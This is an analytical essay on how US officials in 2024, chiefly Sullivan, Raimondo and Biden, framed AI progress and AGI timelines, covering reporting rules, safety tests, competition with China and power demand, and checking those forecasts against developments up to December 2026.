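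| Section 1(e): certain prediction "is impossible" | Hedges | Any forecast, though high confidence remains possible |
| Section 1(e): AI "may continue" to become more powerful | Hedges | Whether progress goes on, and how far |
| Section 1(g): AI "is likely to affect almost all domains" | Hedges | When the effects arrive, and how large they are |
| Section 7: "future paradigms may rely on different" artifacts | Hedges | Whether the current approach lasts |
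| Deadlines and yearly reports | Neither | They schedule the agencies' work |

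## Sullivan's speech: rapid change and two opposed forecasts

On the day Biden issued the memorandum, Sullivan told officers and officials at National Defense University that some experts expected enormous advances in AI "well within this decade" and that others expected AI to stall. Biden put no date on any level of AI capability in the memorandum.

Sullivan mentioned both forecasts while explaining how AI differed from earlier leaps such as electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet. He said that AI was developing unusually fast, that its future was unusually uncertain, and that private companies were leading its development instead of the government. Only the speed and the uncertainty are relevant to when something like AGI might arrive.

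### Protein folding as evidence of speed

Sullivan said the frontier of AI was advancing "more rapidly than we've seen with other technologies". He stated this as his own view, without hedging, but he was describing the pace in 2024 rather than predicting where it would lead.

His evidence came from biology. A protein is a long molecule that folds into a particular shape, and knowing that shape helps scientists understand how it interacts with other molecules and develop treatments. By Sullivan's figures, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins by 2018, sometimes after years of work with advanced microscopes and X-rays. Google DeepMind then showed that AI could predict a structure without laboratory work. By 2022 the company had released predictions for hundreds of millions of proteins, almost all that are known to science. Even 200 million would be more than 1,300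 times the earlier total.

Sullivan asked his listeners to imagine "that same pace of change" in the sciences that affected their work, such as nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth. Protein folding alone is weak support for expecting that pace in other fields. The two totals count different things, since the first is for structures that people measured and the second is for structures that a program predicted. Protein folding also suited AI unusually well. DeepMind's system, AlphaFold, learned from a public archive of 150,000 structures that biologists had already measured, and researchers could check its predictions against new measurements. Designers of stealth aircraft have no comparable public archive.

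Also, anyone illustrating speed will naturally pick a fast case. To judge the general claim, Sullivan's audience would have needed to know how many other scientific problems researchers had tried to solve with AI, and how often they had made no progress.

AlphaFold is also a narrow system. It is an excellent example of a transformative capability, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract, so its success is weak evidence about whether AGI was near.

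### "Six weeks from now"

Sullivan then said that a specific AI application "could look fundamentally different six weeks from now", let alone in six months or six years. Six weeks is the shortest period in the speech, but the claim is limited. He said "could", and he was talking about an application, meaning a tool for a particular job such as sorting satellite images. Such a tool can change completely when its supplier swaps in a newer model or an engineer connects it to better data, even if the world's best models stay the same.

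Later in the speech he said that AI systems were advancing "every few months", a slower and more believable pace. Six weeks from the speech was December 5, 2024, and the safety institutes' tests of o1 that month showed little advance on earlier models. At least on those measures, the frontier had not been transformed by then.

Sullivan apparently gave another example that day that fits the modest reading. In *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), Gavoor, an associate dean at George Washington University's law school who was in the audience, recalled Sullivan describing a precision missile. Gavoor explained that the missile's hardware might stay the same for years while its software changed perhaps monthly, to keep ahead of an enemy's electronic warfare. A military could update its software every month without AGI, though it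 would have to buy and test things very differently.

### Ten years against fifty

Towards the end of the speech, Sullivan repeated a favourite line of Biden's, that the next 10 years would bring more technological change than the last 50, and added, "He's right." Sullivan thus endorsed this forecast, but not the experts' forecasts.

A month earlier, on September 24, the president had made a bolder version of the claim at the United Nations. In *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, Biden (2024) argued that there would be more technological change "in the next 2 to 10 years" than in the last 50. The average pace of change would have to be more than five times that of the last 50 years if this took 10 years, and more than 25 times if it took two. Biden then said that "nothing is certain" about how AI would evolve.

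Biden (2021), in *Address to Joint Session of Congress*, used the line 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while asking for more money for research. He attributed the coming change to "artificial intelligence and so much more". By 2023 he was introducing the line to American and Indian technology leaders with the words "you've heard me say this a number of times", according to the transcript from the American Presidency Project. That July, after repeating the idea for at least two years, Biden (2023) called it "an astounding revelation to me" in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, which he gave with the heads of seven AI companies beside him.

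| When | Audience | Period compared with the last 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Congress | 10 years |
| 2023 | American and Indian technology leaders | 10 years, "and maybe in the next few years" |
| July 2023 | Leaders of seven AI companies | 10 years, "or even in the next few years" |
| September 2024 | United Nations | "2 to 10 years" |
| October 2024 (Sullivan) | National Defense University | 10 years |

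The periods Biden named became shorter after ChatGPT appeared. Perhaps his advisers were telling him more dramatic things, or perhaps the line became more exaggerated with repetition. Sullivan returned to the mildest version. The ten years restart each time someone repeats the line, so the deadline moved from 2031 to 2034 without anyone announcing a change.

Critics had attacked the claim well before Sullivan endorsed it. In *Biden Prediction of More Technological Progress in the Next 10 Years* (2023), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, listed one innovation for each year from 1973 to 2023. The AlphaFold database, the entry for 2021, is one of 51. The think tank noted that new technology spreads slowly. A Motorola executive made the first mobile phone call in New York in 1973, the phones went on sale a decade later, and they didn't overtake landlines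 in American homes until 2016. It also argued that innovation gets harder because earlier inventors have already found the basic ideas and later ones have to build much more complex things.

The point about slow spread is strong. The point about difficulty is weaker for AI, because AI may speed up research itself, in which case harder problems needn't take longer. But the main problem with Biden's claim is that nobody has a unit for technological change. The two-year period ended in September 2026, and it would be hard to argue that it brought more change than the half-century that produced the mobile phone, the web and GPS. But Biden said "2 to 10" years, so his claim can't be ruled out before 2034.

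### The two forecasts

Sullivan said that over four years he had consulted scientists, heads of AI laboratories, "hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest data centres), engineers and civil society groups. He said they all agreed that AI was having a profound effect but disagreed about what would come next, and he described the two ends of the range of their predictions.

In the faster forecast Sullivan described, some experts thought the AI revolution had barely begun. They expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", and thought this could happen within the decade. If they were right, he said, the world could be "on the cusp" of a technological change with few equals in history.

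Experts who forecast slower progress believed that AI "has or soon will plateau", or would at least slow down considerably, and that more dramatic breakthroughs were much further off. They still thought AI would be consequential, and that the "last-mile work" of applying existing capabilities would matter most for the foreseeable future.

The fast forecast is closer to a prediction of AGI than anything in the memorandum. Capabilities that build on themselves sound like AI that helps to produce better AI, and "well within this decade" suggests 2027 or 2028 more than 2030. But no one in Sullivan's account says that AI will match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sullivan also hedges the forecast by attributing it only to "some experts", saying the growth "could" be fast, and qualifying the historic shift with an "if" and another "could".

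Sullivan attributed both forecasts to experts and endorsed neither. He called them "vastly different, with vastly different implications" and said the degree of uncertainty was unprecedented. He didn't name the experts or say how many held each view. Some of the people he had met ran companies that needed investors to believe the fast forecast, which is a reason for a careful official to report it without endorsing it.

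Later in the speech he separated changes already here, such as AI in logistics and intelligence analysis, from those on the horizon, such as tools that "will transform" how the military trains and fights, and those "we truly cannot predict", either in form or in speed. The last category is probably the best short statement of his position that day. It is slightly at odds with his saying "He's right" about the president's ten-years line, because it is hard to see how the next decade could have brought change at five times the old pace if AI had stalled in 2024. His agreement suggests that he leaned towards expecting fast progress, but it is weak evidence, since a national security adviser was unlikely to tell a room of officers that a statistic the president favoured was wrong.

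### 2025, 2027 and 2030

Sullivan said the government had to be prepared for the whole range of possibilities for AI "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". These are the only future years in the speech, and he attached no capability to any of them, including 2027. In his account, AI might be advancing rapidly or stalled at each date. The years are much more plausible as checkpoints than as predicted arrival dates, since 2025 was only ten weeks away.

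Sullivan's insistence on readiness is weak evidence of what he expected, as are the memorandum's orders to test models. Let p be the chance that the fast forecast comes true, C the cost of preparing for it, and L the loss if it comes true and the government isn't ready. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L, which can be a small probability if L is much larger than C.

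If, for illustration, C is 5 and L is 100, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 5%. An official who puts the chance at 6% and another who puts it at 90% should both prepare, and they could give the same speech about it. If preparation would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10%, so a sceptic could still have reason to prepare.

Costly preparation would be more revealing. If C were 60, only someone who thought the fast forecast more likely than not would pay for it. Most of what Biden ordered in the memorandum was fairly cheap by the standards of national security, such as tests, reports, working groups and guidance. (Sullivan's call for vast new electricity supplies was much more expensive, but he justified it by the danger of falling behind competitors.)

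Spending decisions can also show which forecast officials are relying on. If an agency could afford either a computing centre for much larger models or a programme to train its analysts on existing ones, its managers would have to favour one forecast over the other. Sullivan mostly avoided such choices. He wanted agencies to adopt the most advanced systems soon after companies developed them, which makes sense whether AI is about to advance rapidly or has stalled and only adoption remains.

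### Was equal billing a signal?

But Sullivan could have left the fast forecast out, since officials don't prepare audiences for every conceivable event. Instead, the national security adviser told future commanders that serious people expected exponential growth in AI within the decade, and he put that view first. He must have thought its probability was too high to ignore. On the illustrative numbers, that means at least several percent, much more than many officials would have said a few years earlier.

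This seems right, but it only sets a minimum. Sullivan presented the two forecasts on equal terms, but that doesn't mean he thought them equally likely. He described the two ends of a range without saying where between them he expected AI progress to fall. He spent about 60 words on the fast view and about 85 on the plateau view, including a defence of the people who held it.

If Sullivan meant to send a signal, at least some of his audience missed it. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* begins its account of the speech with his warning about deploying AI too slowly and mentions neither forecast. In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Gavoor focused on procurement and how the government would use privately built technology. When asked about the mood in the room, he described enthusiasm among the political appointees and said nothing about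 AGI or timelines.

Sullivan may have been less guarded in the conversation that followed the speech, which the White House left out of its transcript. Hinton (2024), in *APNSA Sullivan AI Fireside Chat Hosted by National Defense University*, recorded the event on video. The recording lasts almost 64 minutes, and the speech alone would take about half an hour, so there was time for a fair number of questions. The military's page for the video has no transcript. Gavoor recalled a few remarks that aren't in the published speech, including the missile example and a comment about working with China against the fentanyl trade, and these probably came from the conversation. None of them concerns how soon AI would advance. That is thin evidence either way, because Gavoor is a lawyer who was mainly interested in other things. (Interviewers put the question to Sullivan directly after he left office.)

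### The forecasts and the record to December 2026

Two years later, the slower forecast needs to be assessed as two claims, since either could have been true without the other. The first was that AI capabilities had stopped growing or soon would, and the second was that applying existing systems would matter most.

The plateau claim was wrong. When the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November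 2026).

In October 2024, Caleb Withers noted that models struggled to stay on track through long tasks. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how a single engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from another programming language into Rust in 11 days. One can still argue that "soon" has not yet run out, though less plausibly each month.

These successes are much broader evidence than Sullivan had in 2024, but they come largely from work that, like protein folding, is easy to check. A proof is right or wrong, and engineers can test whether a program runs.

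The fast forecast has done well so far, including its prediction that capabilities would build on themselves. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that AI was speeding up research, which could lead to a runaway loop, and that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. These dates are forecasts too, and "as soon as" gives only the earliest date. The experts Sullivan quoted had said only that the growth could come "well within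 this decade", so there is still some time for their forecast to come true.

The adoption claim has held up much better than the plateau claim. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep up, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A study by He and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), is more encouraging. It followed 802 developers whose employer had told them to double their output with AI. Their proposed code changes did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a proposed change is an intermediate step, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the gains shrank between the coding and the finished product.

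Scientists describe something similar. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Sullivan's protein example left out this testing. A protein's structure can be predicted without laboratory work, but a treatment based on it still has to go through trials.

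The two ends of Sullivan's spectrum turned out to be less opposed than he made them sound. Capabilities grew about as fast as the optimists had hoped, but the last mile of applying them stayed as slow as the sceptics had warned. It is harder to say whether applying AI mattered more than improving it, because the programmers and scientists of 2026 were applying models far better than any that existed when he spoke.

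## Commerce Department remarks: large effects without a date

Less than four weeks after Sullivan's speech, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described larger effects than he or Biden had. In her prepared remarks for the San Francisco meeting of AI safety institutes, she wrote that AI "has the potential to replace the human mind", and with it "all of us and our work". She gave no year for this or any other effect.

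### "Replace the human mind"

The line completes an argument about jobs. Raimondo wrote that when earlier technologies automated certain tasks, the job market suffered at first, but workers eventually found new jobs and became more productive. She thought AI was different because it "won't just automate one tool or task". A weaver who lost her job to a power loom could learn another trade that needed a human mind. If machines could do everything a mind does, she would have few jobs left to move to, except perhaps physical work.

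Raimondo's claim concerns the breadth of what AI could do. A system that could literally replace the human mind would meet the common definition of AGI, and no other statement in the three texts comes as close to describing one. She presented the claim as her own rather than attributing it to experts.

But "potential" means only that something is possible, so her sentence would be true whether AGI were two or fifty years away, or even if people decided never to build it.

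Raimondo was more guarded about extinction, writing that "some experts even worry" that AI could "go off the rails" and cause it. She attributes this forecast to experts, and it is a weak one, because people can worry about outcomes they consider unlikely. Unlike Sullivan, though, she didn't mention in her speech any experts who expect AI to plateau.

She mentioned mass unemployment several times without predicting it. She described it as something people might "choose to allow", as a threat to take seriously, and as the worse of two possible futures, in which AI leaves "millions without work".

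Raimondo used the phrase "hundreds of millions of AIs deployed everywhere" to describe the better future, in which AI supplements people and creates "incredible abundance", though it sounds more like a forecast. The number measures adoption more than capability, since a company can run many copies of one model, and a hundred million copies of a 2024 chatbot would not be AGI. She did imagine these AIs helping with "the world's hardest problems", which would take much better systems, but her examples were fairly modest. AI could speed up the development of cancer drugs, 97% of which, by her figure, never make it out of clinical trials. It could also help doctors read scans and spare teachers some of their paperwork.

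### A coming transition and a choice

Parts of the speech do assume that change is on its way. Raimondo wrote of "managing the transition that is coming" and of being honest about "the magnitude of change", without qualifiers such as "may" or "potential". But in the next sentence she connected the change to AI becoming "more integrated into society", which could happen with existing systems. She proposed worker training, wider access to technology and a new approach to education throughout "a long career".

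Near the end, Raimondo wrote that "we are still early in AI's development", making the point that there was still time to make decisions. The phrase need not mean that she thought AGI was distant, since the experts behind Sullivan's fast forecast also thought that the AI revolution had barely begun.

Those decisions were Raimondo's main subject. "My primary point today is that we have a choice," she wrote, adding that "we will ultimately decide" what the technology looks like. That message is hard to combine with a forecast. If she had predicted mass unemployment by 2030, she would have been predicting that her own appeal would fail. And if mass unemployment never comes, that won't show she was wrong, because people may have listened to her.

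Raimondo's appeal does assume that AI able to replace most workers may be possible, since there would be no reason to urge people not to build something impossible. Let p be the chance that companies become able to build such AI, and q the chance that they build and deploy it if they can. The chance of replacement is then p × q. An official who puts p at 80% and q at 10% gets 8%, as does one who puts p at 10% and q at 80%, but only the first expects companies to become able to build it. Raimondo was trying to lower q and said very little about p.

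She also treated the timing as something people could choose. She wanted developers to build AI "at a pace that allows us to adjust", which suggests she feared they would otherwise go too fast. Giving a date would not have suited this request, because the timing would depend partly on how her audience responded.

It is less clear that the people she called "we" could decide anything together. She wrote that nobody should release an AI system that "we can't certify" as safe, but the institute's tests were voluntary and it could not block a release. Dario Amodei, whose company had just let the institute test its model, told the same meeting that "we absolutely have to make testing mandatory", according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*.

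### What she said aloud

Raimondo kept the boldest line when she spoke. TIME quoted her as saying of AI, "It has the potential to replace the human mind."

She changed other passages when she spoke. *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) quotes her as saying "We can decide what it looks like", where the prepared text has "will ultimately decide". The prepared wording was a prediction that people will stay in charge of the technology. By saying only that they can, she made the line more of an appeal and less of a forecast. She also added, "You are the ones developing this technology," which put more of the responsibility on the companies in the audience.

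In her spoken remarks, she asked why anyone would allow "the deployment of AI that will cause widespread unemployment". The words "will cause" describe the kind of AI that people could refuse to deploy, though out of context they look like a firm prediction. The word "deployment", which isn't in the prepared version, puts the choice after somebody has built the system.

O'Brien and Ortutay quoted her as speaking of "the possibility of human extinction". In the prepared text, she attributed this worry to experts, but the quotation is too short to show whether she also did so when she spoke. Six days after the speech, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) described her as opening the meeting with a warning of extinction, without mentioning experts. The advocacy group was campaigning for mandatory tests, so it had a reason to prefer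 this stronger version.

Her delivery was more alarming than her prepared text only in places. She had planned to say that advancing AI as fast as possible without considering the consequences was "not the right or smart thing to do". According to TIME, she said that advancing AI "is the right thing to do" but that rushing it wasn't smart. Government Technology reported that she was blunter than her text about the misuse of AI for bioterrorism, saying that it "gets pretty scary pretty fast". None of these accounts quotes the lines about the coming transition or the hundreds of millions of AIs, so she may not have spoken them.

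### The strategic vision and Kelly's remarks

Commerce officials had been talking about advanced AI all year, usually in calmer language. On May 21, Raimondo released the AI Safety Institute's strategic vision. She spoke of "recent advances in AI" and "very real dangers" if people developed and deployed it irresponsibly, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The institute planned to test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks". That plan looks ahead a little, but the announcement didn't describe any capability the institute expected to find.

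The problems the institute wanted to solve included a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods. These gaps made it hard to measure how capable a model was, which would have made it difficult to forecast precisely when one would reach a given level.

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, came closer to a forecast in July. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she described models with new capabilities and rising scores on scientific tests, less than two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and said that the "pace of innovation is likely to continue". Three months later, Biden wrote in the memorandum only that AI "may continue" to become more powerful. Kelly may have gone further because she was speaking in an interview and didn't need two dozen agencies to agree with her. She didn't say how long the pace would last or where it would lead,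 and she had good reason not to, since she said that developers themselves "continue to be surprised" by what new models can do.

She said that "what is true now may not be true in six months" to explain why the institute would keep revising its guidance on the misuse of AI. In August she made the same point about methods for watermarking and detecting AI-generated content, in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). Advice on watermarks can go out of date in six months without any large advance in AI, so her remark need not mean she expected one.

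In that interview Kelly also said that her job included identifying risks that "may not be here today". But she stressed present harms as well, calling them "existential for people on a daily basis", and gave the example of the spread of child sexual abuse material and of sexual images made without consent. In debates about AGI, "existential" usually refers to human extinction, so quoting that word alone would misrepresent her.

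Kelly kept the same balance in a September interview with TIME, *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), speaking of risks "in the here and now" and of "keeping our eye on the horizon". In December, three weeks after Raimondo's speech, she discussed the weaknesses of existing systems at a Reuters conference. Insurance Journal (2024) reported her saying that policymakers could hardly recommend safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work".

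### The September reporting proposal

The department's most forward-looking document of 2024 was a draft regulation that would require the leading AI developers to report on their work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, announced it on September 9 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Raimondo said in the announcement that AI "is progressing rapidly", according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirements for AI Firms*.

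Under the full proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions about security, ownership of the model and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

The bureau noted that this threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", so it was writing rules mainly for models that nobody had released. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters. Officials probably expected models to keep growing, since they would otherwise have had little reason to write such a rule.

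Kelly had said in July, however, that most models on the market used up to about 10^25 operations, and she gave GPT-4 as an example. The threshold was only ten times that amount. Based on her figure, Caleb Withers's forecast for 2030 comes to about 10^29 operations, or a thousand times the threshold.

A company could also take that one step quickly. The proposal covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, but even at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. A six-month planning window was long enough to give the government notice before such a run began.

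Computation is also an imperfect guide to capability. Kelly pointed out that smaller, more efficient models were doing better on scientific tests, and said that the institute looked for a "substantial increase in capabilities", whatever the model's size. The reporting threshold could therefore exclude a breakthrough model or include a disappointing one.

The proposal contains one statement that looks like a timeline claim. In its analysis of costs to small businesses, the bureau wrote that AI development and implementation "are expected to advance over the next few years" to explain why more companies might later have to report. The statement gives a rough period but no capability, and very few people would have disagreed with it.

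Companies would also have to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself, or copy itself onto other computers. Computer viruses have done this for decades without being intelligent. Asking for the results doesn't imply that the bureau expected a model to succeed.

The bureau's argument was mostly about the defence industry. It wrote that manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and that more general models could improve those products. The bureau had a legal reason to focus on defence, since it was relying on the Defense Production Act, a law about the country's capacity to supply its own defence. A prediction about AGI would have added little to the legal case, so its absence is weak evidence about what officials believed.

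### What the department had measured

The day before Raimondo spoke, her department's AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the model with its previous version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. In her prepared text, Raimondo called the test the first of its kind conducted jointly by governments but didn't discuss the results.

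The British results, like the American ones, were mostly undramatic. The upgraded model solved 36% of "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, compared with 29% for the best comparison model, and 66% of software engineering tasks, compared with 64%. US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

The largest gain in the British results was in general reasoning, where the model succeeded on 47% of tasks and the best comparison model on 35%. This is probably the result most relevant to a claim about replacing the human mind, but the model still failed more than half the tasks. In their technical report, however, US AISI and UK AISI said they expected users to find further ways to improve its performance.

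So Raimondo can't have based her boldest statement on what the tested model could do. She must have been thinking of later systems, and she could not have predicted when they would arrive from a test of one model at one time.

The department also had confidential answers from AI companies to a mandatory survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security had sent it in January 2024 to companies that were developing the largest models or planning to. The survey collected the information that Biden had asked for in his executive order, including planned training. Raimondo may therefore have known more about the companies' plans than outsiders did, though she didn't mention the survey in her speech.

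| Statement (2024) | About existing models | About future capability |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vision, May | "Recent advances" and their dangers | "Emerging" risks, which it doesn't describe |
| Kelly, July | New capabilities and rising test scores | Pace of innovation "likely to continue" |
| Kelly, August | Abusive AI-generated images | Risks that "may not be here today" |
| Kelly, September | Risks "in the here and now" | "Keeping our eye on the horizon" |
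| Reporting proposal, September | AI in military equipment and cybersecurity | Larger models that companies plan to train within six months |
| Joint test, November | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three comparison models | None |
| Kelly, December | Safeguards that may not work | None |

### Did Raimondo expect AGI?

There is a reasonable case that she did. Her contrast between AI and earlier technologies makes sense only if AI could take over both the old jobs and the new ones that displaced workers would move to, which requires something close to AGI. She wrote of a coming transition as a fact and didn't suggest that progress might stall. Her listeners would also have known about forecasts such as Amodei's, so when she told them that AI could replace the human mind, she must have known that many of them would think of AGI.

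More of the text supports reading the speech as a warning about choices. Raimondo said the choice was her primary point, and she hedged her mentions of the most extreme effects, attributed them to others or phrased them as questions. She was asking companies to be careful when she had no power to make them, and describing a frightening possibility is an obvious way to persuade them.

Her remedies also fit slow change better than fast. Retraining workers and restructuring education take many years, and they are worthwhile only if people will still have jobs to train for. Someone who expected machines to match the human mind by 2027 would hardly have started there. (Then again, commerce secretaries tend to recommend training programmes whatever the problem is.)

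Raimondo's boldest line is better read as a warning, but she evidently thought AI at or near the level of AGI was plausible enough to raise with the people who might build it. She came closest to giving a timescale in her closing lines, where she wrote that the people in the room and at companies around the world "will develop the defining technology of this century". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, which publicised the meeting, she had called AI the defining technology "of our generation". If she meant the technology that could replace the human mind, she expected it within her listeners' working lives, which for the youngest could last into the 2060s.

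## Whether the urgency came from competition with China

Raimondo wanted companies to go slowly enough for people to adjust, but Biden and Sullivan mostly wanted the government to hurry. Their calls for speed don't imply that they expected far stronger AI soon. If every soldier in a rival army has just received night-vision goggles, a general has to hurry to buy some too, even if nobody ever invents a better pair. Conversely, an official who expected AGI within two years might tell agencies to wait, because whatever they bought now would soon be obsolete.

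### The argument from competition

The administration's public case for hurrying has four steps:

1. AI already has military and intelligence uses.
2. America's rivals, above all China, are adopting it for those uses.
3. If American agencies adopt it more slowly, the United States will lose its lead.
4. The agencies must therefore hurry.

There is good evidence that AI has national security uses. A senior official listed cybersecurity, counterintelligence and military logistics on the White House background press call. Emelia Probasco of CSET pointed to the Maven Smart System, which the 18th Airborne Corps was already using. She thought it had greatly improved how the Army directs artillery fire.

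The public evidence about rivals is thinner. The official on the call said China saw "similar opportunities" to modernise its forces and intelligence services, which describes what China wanted. Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, gave a reason for that interest, which is that the Chinese military's centralised, bureaucratic decision-making may be too slow for future battlefields, and some Chinese defence experts hope AI could automate part of it. But no official on the call or in the speeches gave a figure for how quickly China was adopting AI. Sullivan did say China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year, but that money funds research more than adoption.

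A country can lose its lead through slow adoption even if AI doesn't improve. Suppose a country's advantage from AI is the capability of its models multiplied by the share of suitable tasks in which it uses them. If American models score 100 and a rival's score 80, but the Americans use theirs in 30% of those tasks and the rival in 60%, the rival leads by 48 to 30 with worse models. Doubling the capability of both countries' models would double the existing gap, putting the rival ahead by 96 to 60.

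A plateau could even make adoption more important. If the best models stopped improving, the rival's models would probably catch up eventually, and the two sides would then differ only in how well they used them.

Ben Buchanan, the former White House AI adviser, made the same point with a historical example in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026). Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe. The example is imperfect because tanks improved a great deal between the wars. But many French tanks in 1940 were at least as good as the German ones, so much of the difference lay in how the two armies used them.

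### Removing the expected progress

If an urgent passage still makes sense without the assumption that AI models will improve, it is poor evidence that the speaker expected progress, although the speaker may have expected it anyway.

On the press call, an official said the administration's approach rested on the premise that frontier AI capabilities were "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". "Poised" puts the effects in the future, but the official was talking about capabilities that the revolution in large language models had already produced, so the statement makes sense without an expectation of AGI. So does the other official's warning that a failure to adopt the technology could expose the country to "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China", because a rival can cause a surprise by finding a new use for an existing model.

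The officials also described the current stage as one of "pilots and some important experimentation", meant partly to find out which missions suited which systems. Organisations run this kind of trial when they are learning to use technology they can already buy.

The news agency AFP made the call sound more like a forecast. It wrote, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, that officials expected "rapidly evolving" AI to "unleash" military and intelligence competition between global powers. The official had described AI as shaping a competition, which could already have been under way for years, and had not mentioned the pace of progress in that sentence.

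In section 1(f) of the memorandum, Biden wrote that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it acts with "responsible speed" to use AI for national security and to keep American AI safe. Because this comes straight after his statement that AI may continue to become more powerful, it is natural to read it as a consequence. But the warning works just as well on its own, with the models of October 2024. (China isn't named in section 1(f) or anywhere else in the public memorandum, as CSIS pointed out, though few readers can have wondered who the competitors were.)

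Competition with China also easily explains Sullivan's best-known line from the speech. He told the officers that the country could have the best team and still lose by failing to "put it on the field". He was warning against failing to use AI that the country already had.

Sullivan wanted agencies to adopt the most advanced systems "just after they're developed," which fits an expectation of continued progress slightly better than an expectation of a stall. If AI stalled, an agency would only have to catch up once. It would need a lasting ability to buy quickly only if better models kept appearing, though these could be modest upgrades like those to ordinary software.

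Biden used the phrase "strategic surprise" too, in section 3(a), but he listed avoiding it among the benefits of leading the world in AI development. That is harder to explain without progress, since a rival can't unveil a startlingly better model if models have stopped getting better. Several other passages about rivals give mixed results:

| Passage | Without expected progress |
|---|---|
| Memorandum, section 3.1(a): competitors may soon put more into research than American developers can match | Weaker, since rivals could draw level but not pull far ahead |
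| Section 3.1(d): the United States must keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips | Weaker, though better chips also make existing models cheaper to run |
| Section 3.2: agencies must protect AI companies from foreign spies | Still makes sense, because existing models are worth stealing |
| Section 4.1(d): agencies need better ways to buy AI | Still makes sense |
| Sullivan: Congress should fund more research | Weaker, though research can also find new uses for existing models |

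### Tens or even hundreds of gigawatts

Competition explains the passage about electricity least well. Sullivan said that the country would "risk falling behind" unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power to the grid" within a few years. Competition was his reason for adding power, but it doesn't explain why he thought so much was needed.

CSIS compared Sullivan's figures with total US generating capacity, about 1,250 gigawatts. It estimated that, at the upper end, AI might account for as much as a quarter of the country's electricity consumption. Even 50 gigawatts would be 4% of that capacity. Nobody would have needed nearly this much power if models had stayed as they were in 2024 and people had kept using them about as much. Sullivan must have had in mind much wider use, much larger systems, or both.

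Wider use of existing chatbots could account for the lower figures. If a chatbot uses three watt-hours of electricity per answer, which is probably on the high side, ten gigawatts running around the clock would supply ten answers a day to each of the world's eight billion people. Existing chatbots might reach that level if businesses built them into everything they did. A hundred gigawatts would supply a hundred answers a day per person. It is hard to see where that demand would come from unless AI were doing long tasks by itself, which takes far more electricity per task and which the models of 2024 were not good at.

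Some signs also suggest that Sullivan was thinking about larger systems. He gave the warning while explaining how the United States could keep its lead in developing AI, before he turned to how agencies should use it. A training cluster of 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, needs 150 megawatts, so a hundred gigawatts would run more than 650 of them. Someone who thinks the country may need that much power for AI probably expects either much larger clusters or an enormous number of customers for their output.

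There are reasons to discount the figure. Solar panels produce only about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so 100 gigawatts of solar capacity provides an average of roughly 25 gigawatts. Six weeks after the speech, Buchanan told CSIS that the country also needed more electricity for electric vehicles and new factories, after about 25 years without a surge in demand, though Sullivan was talking specifically about infrastructure for AI.

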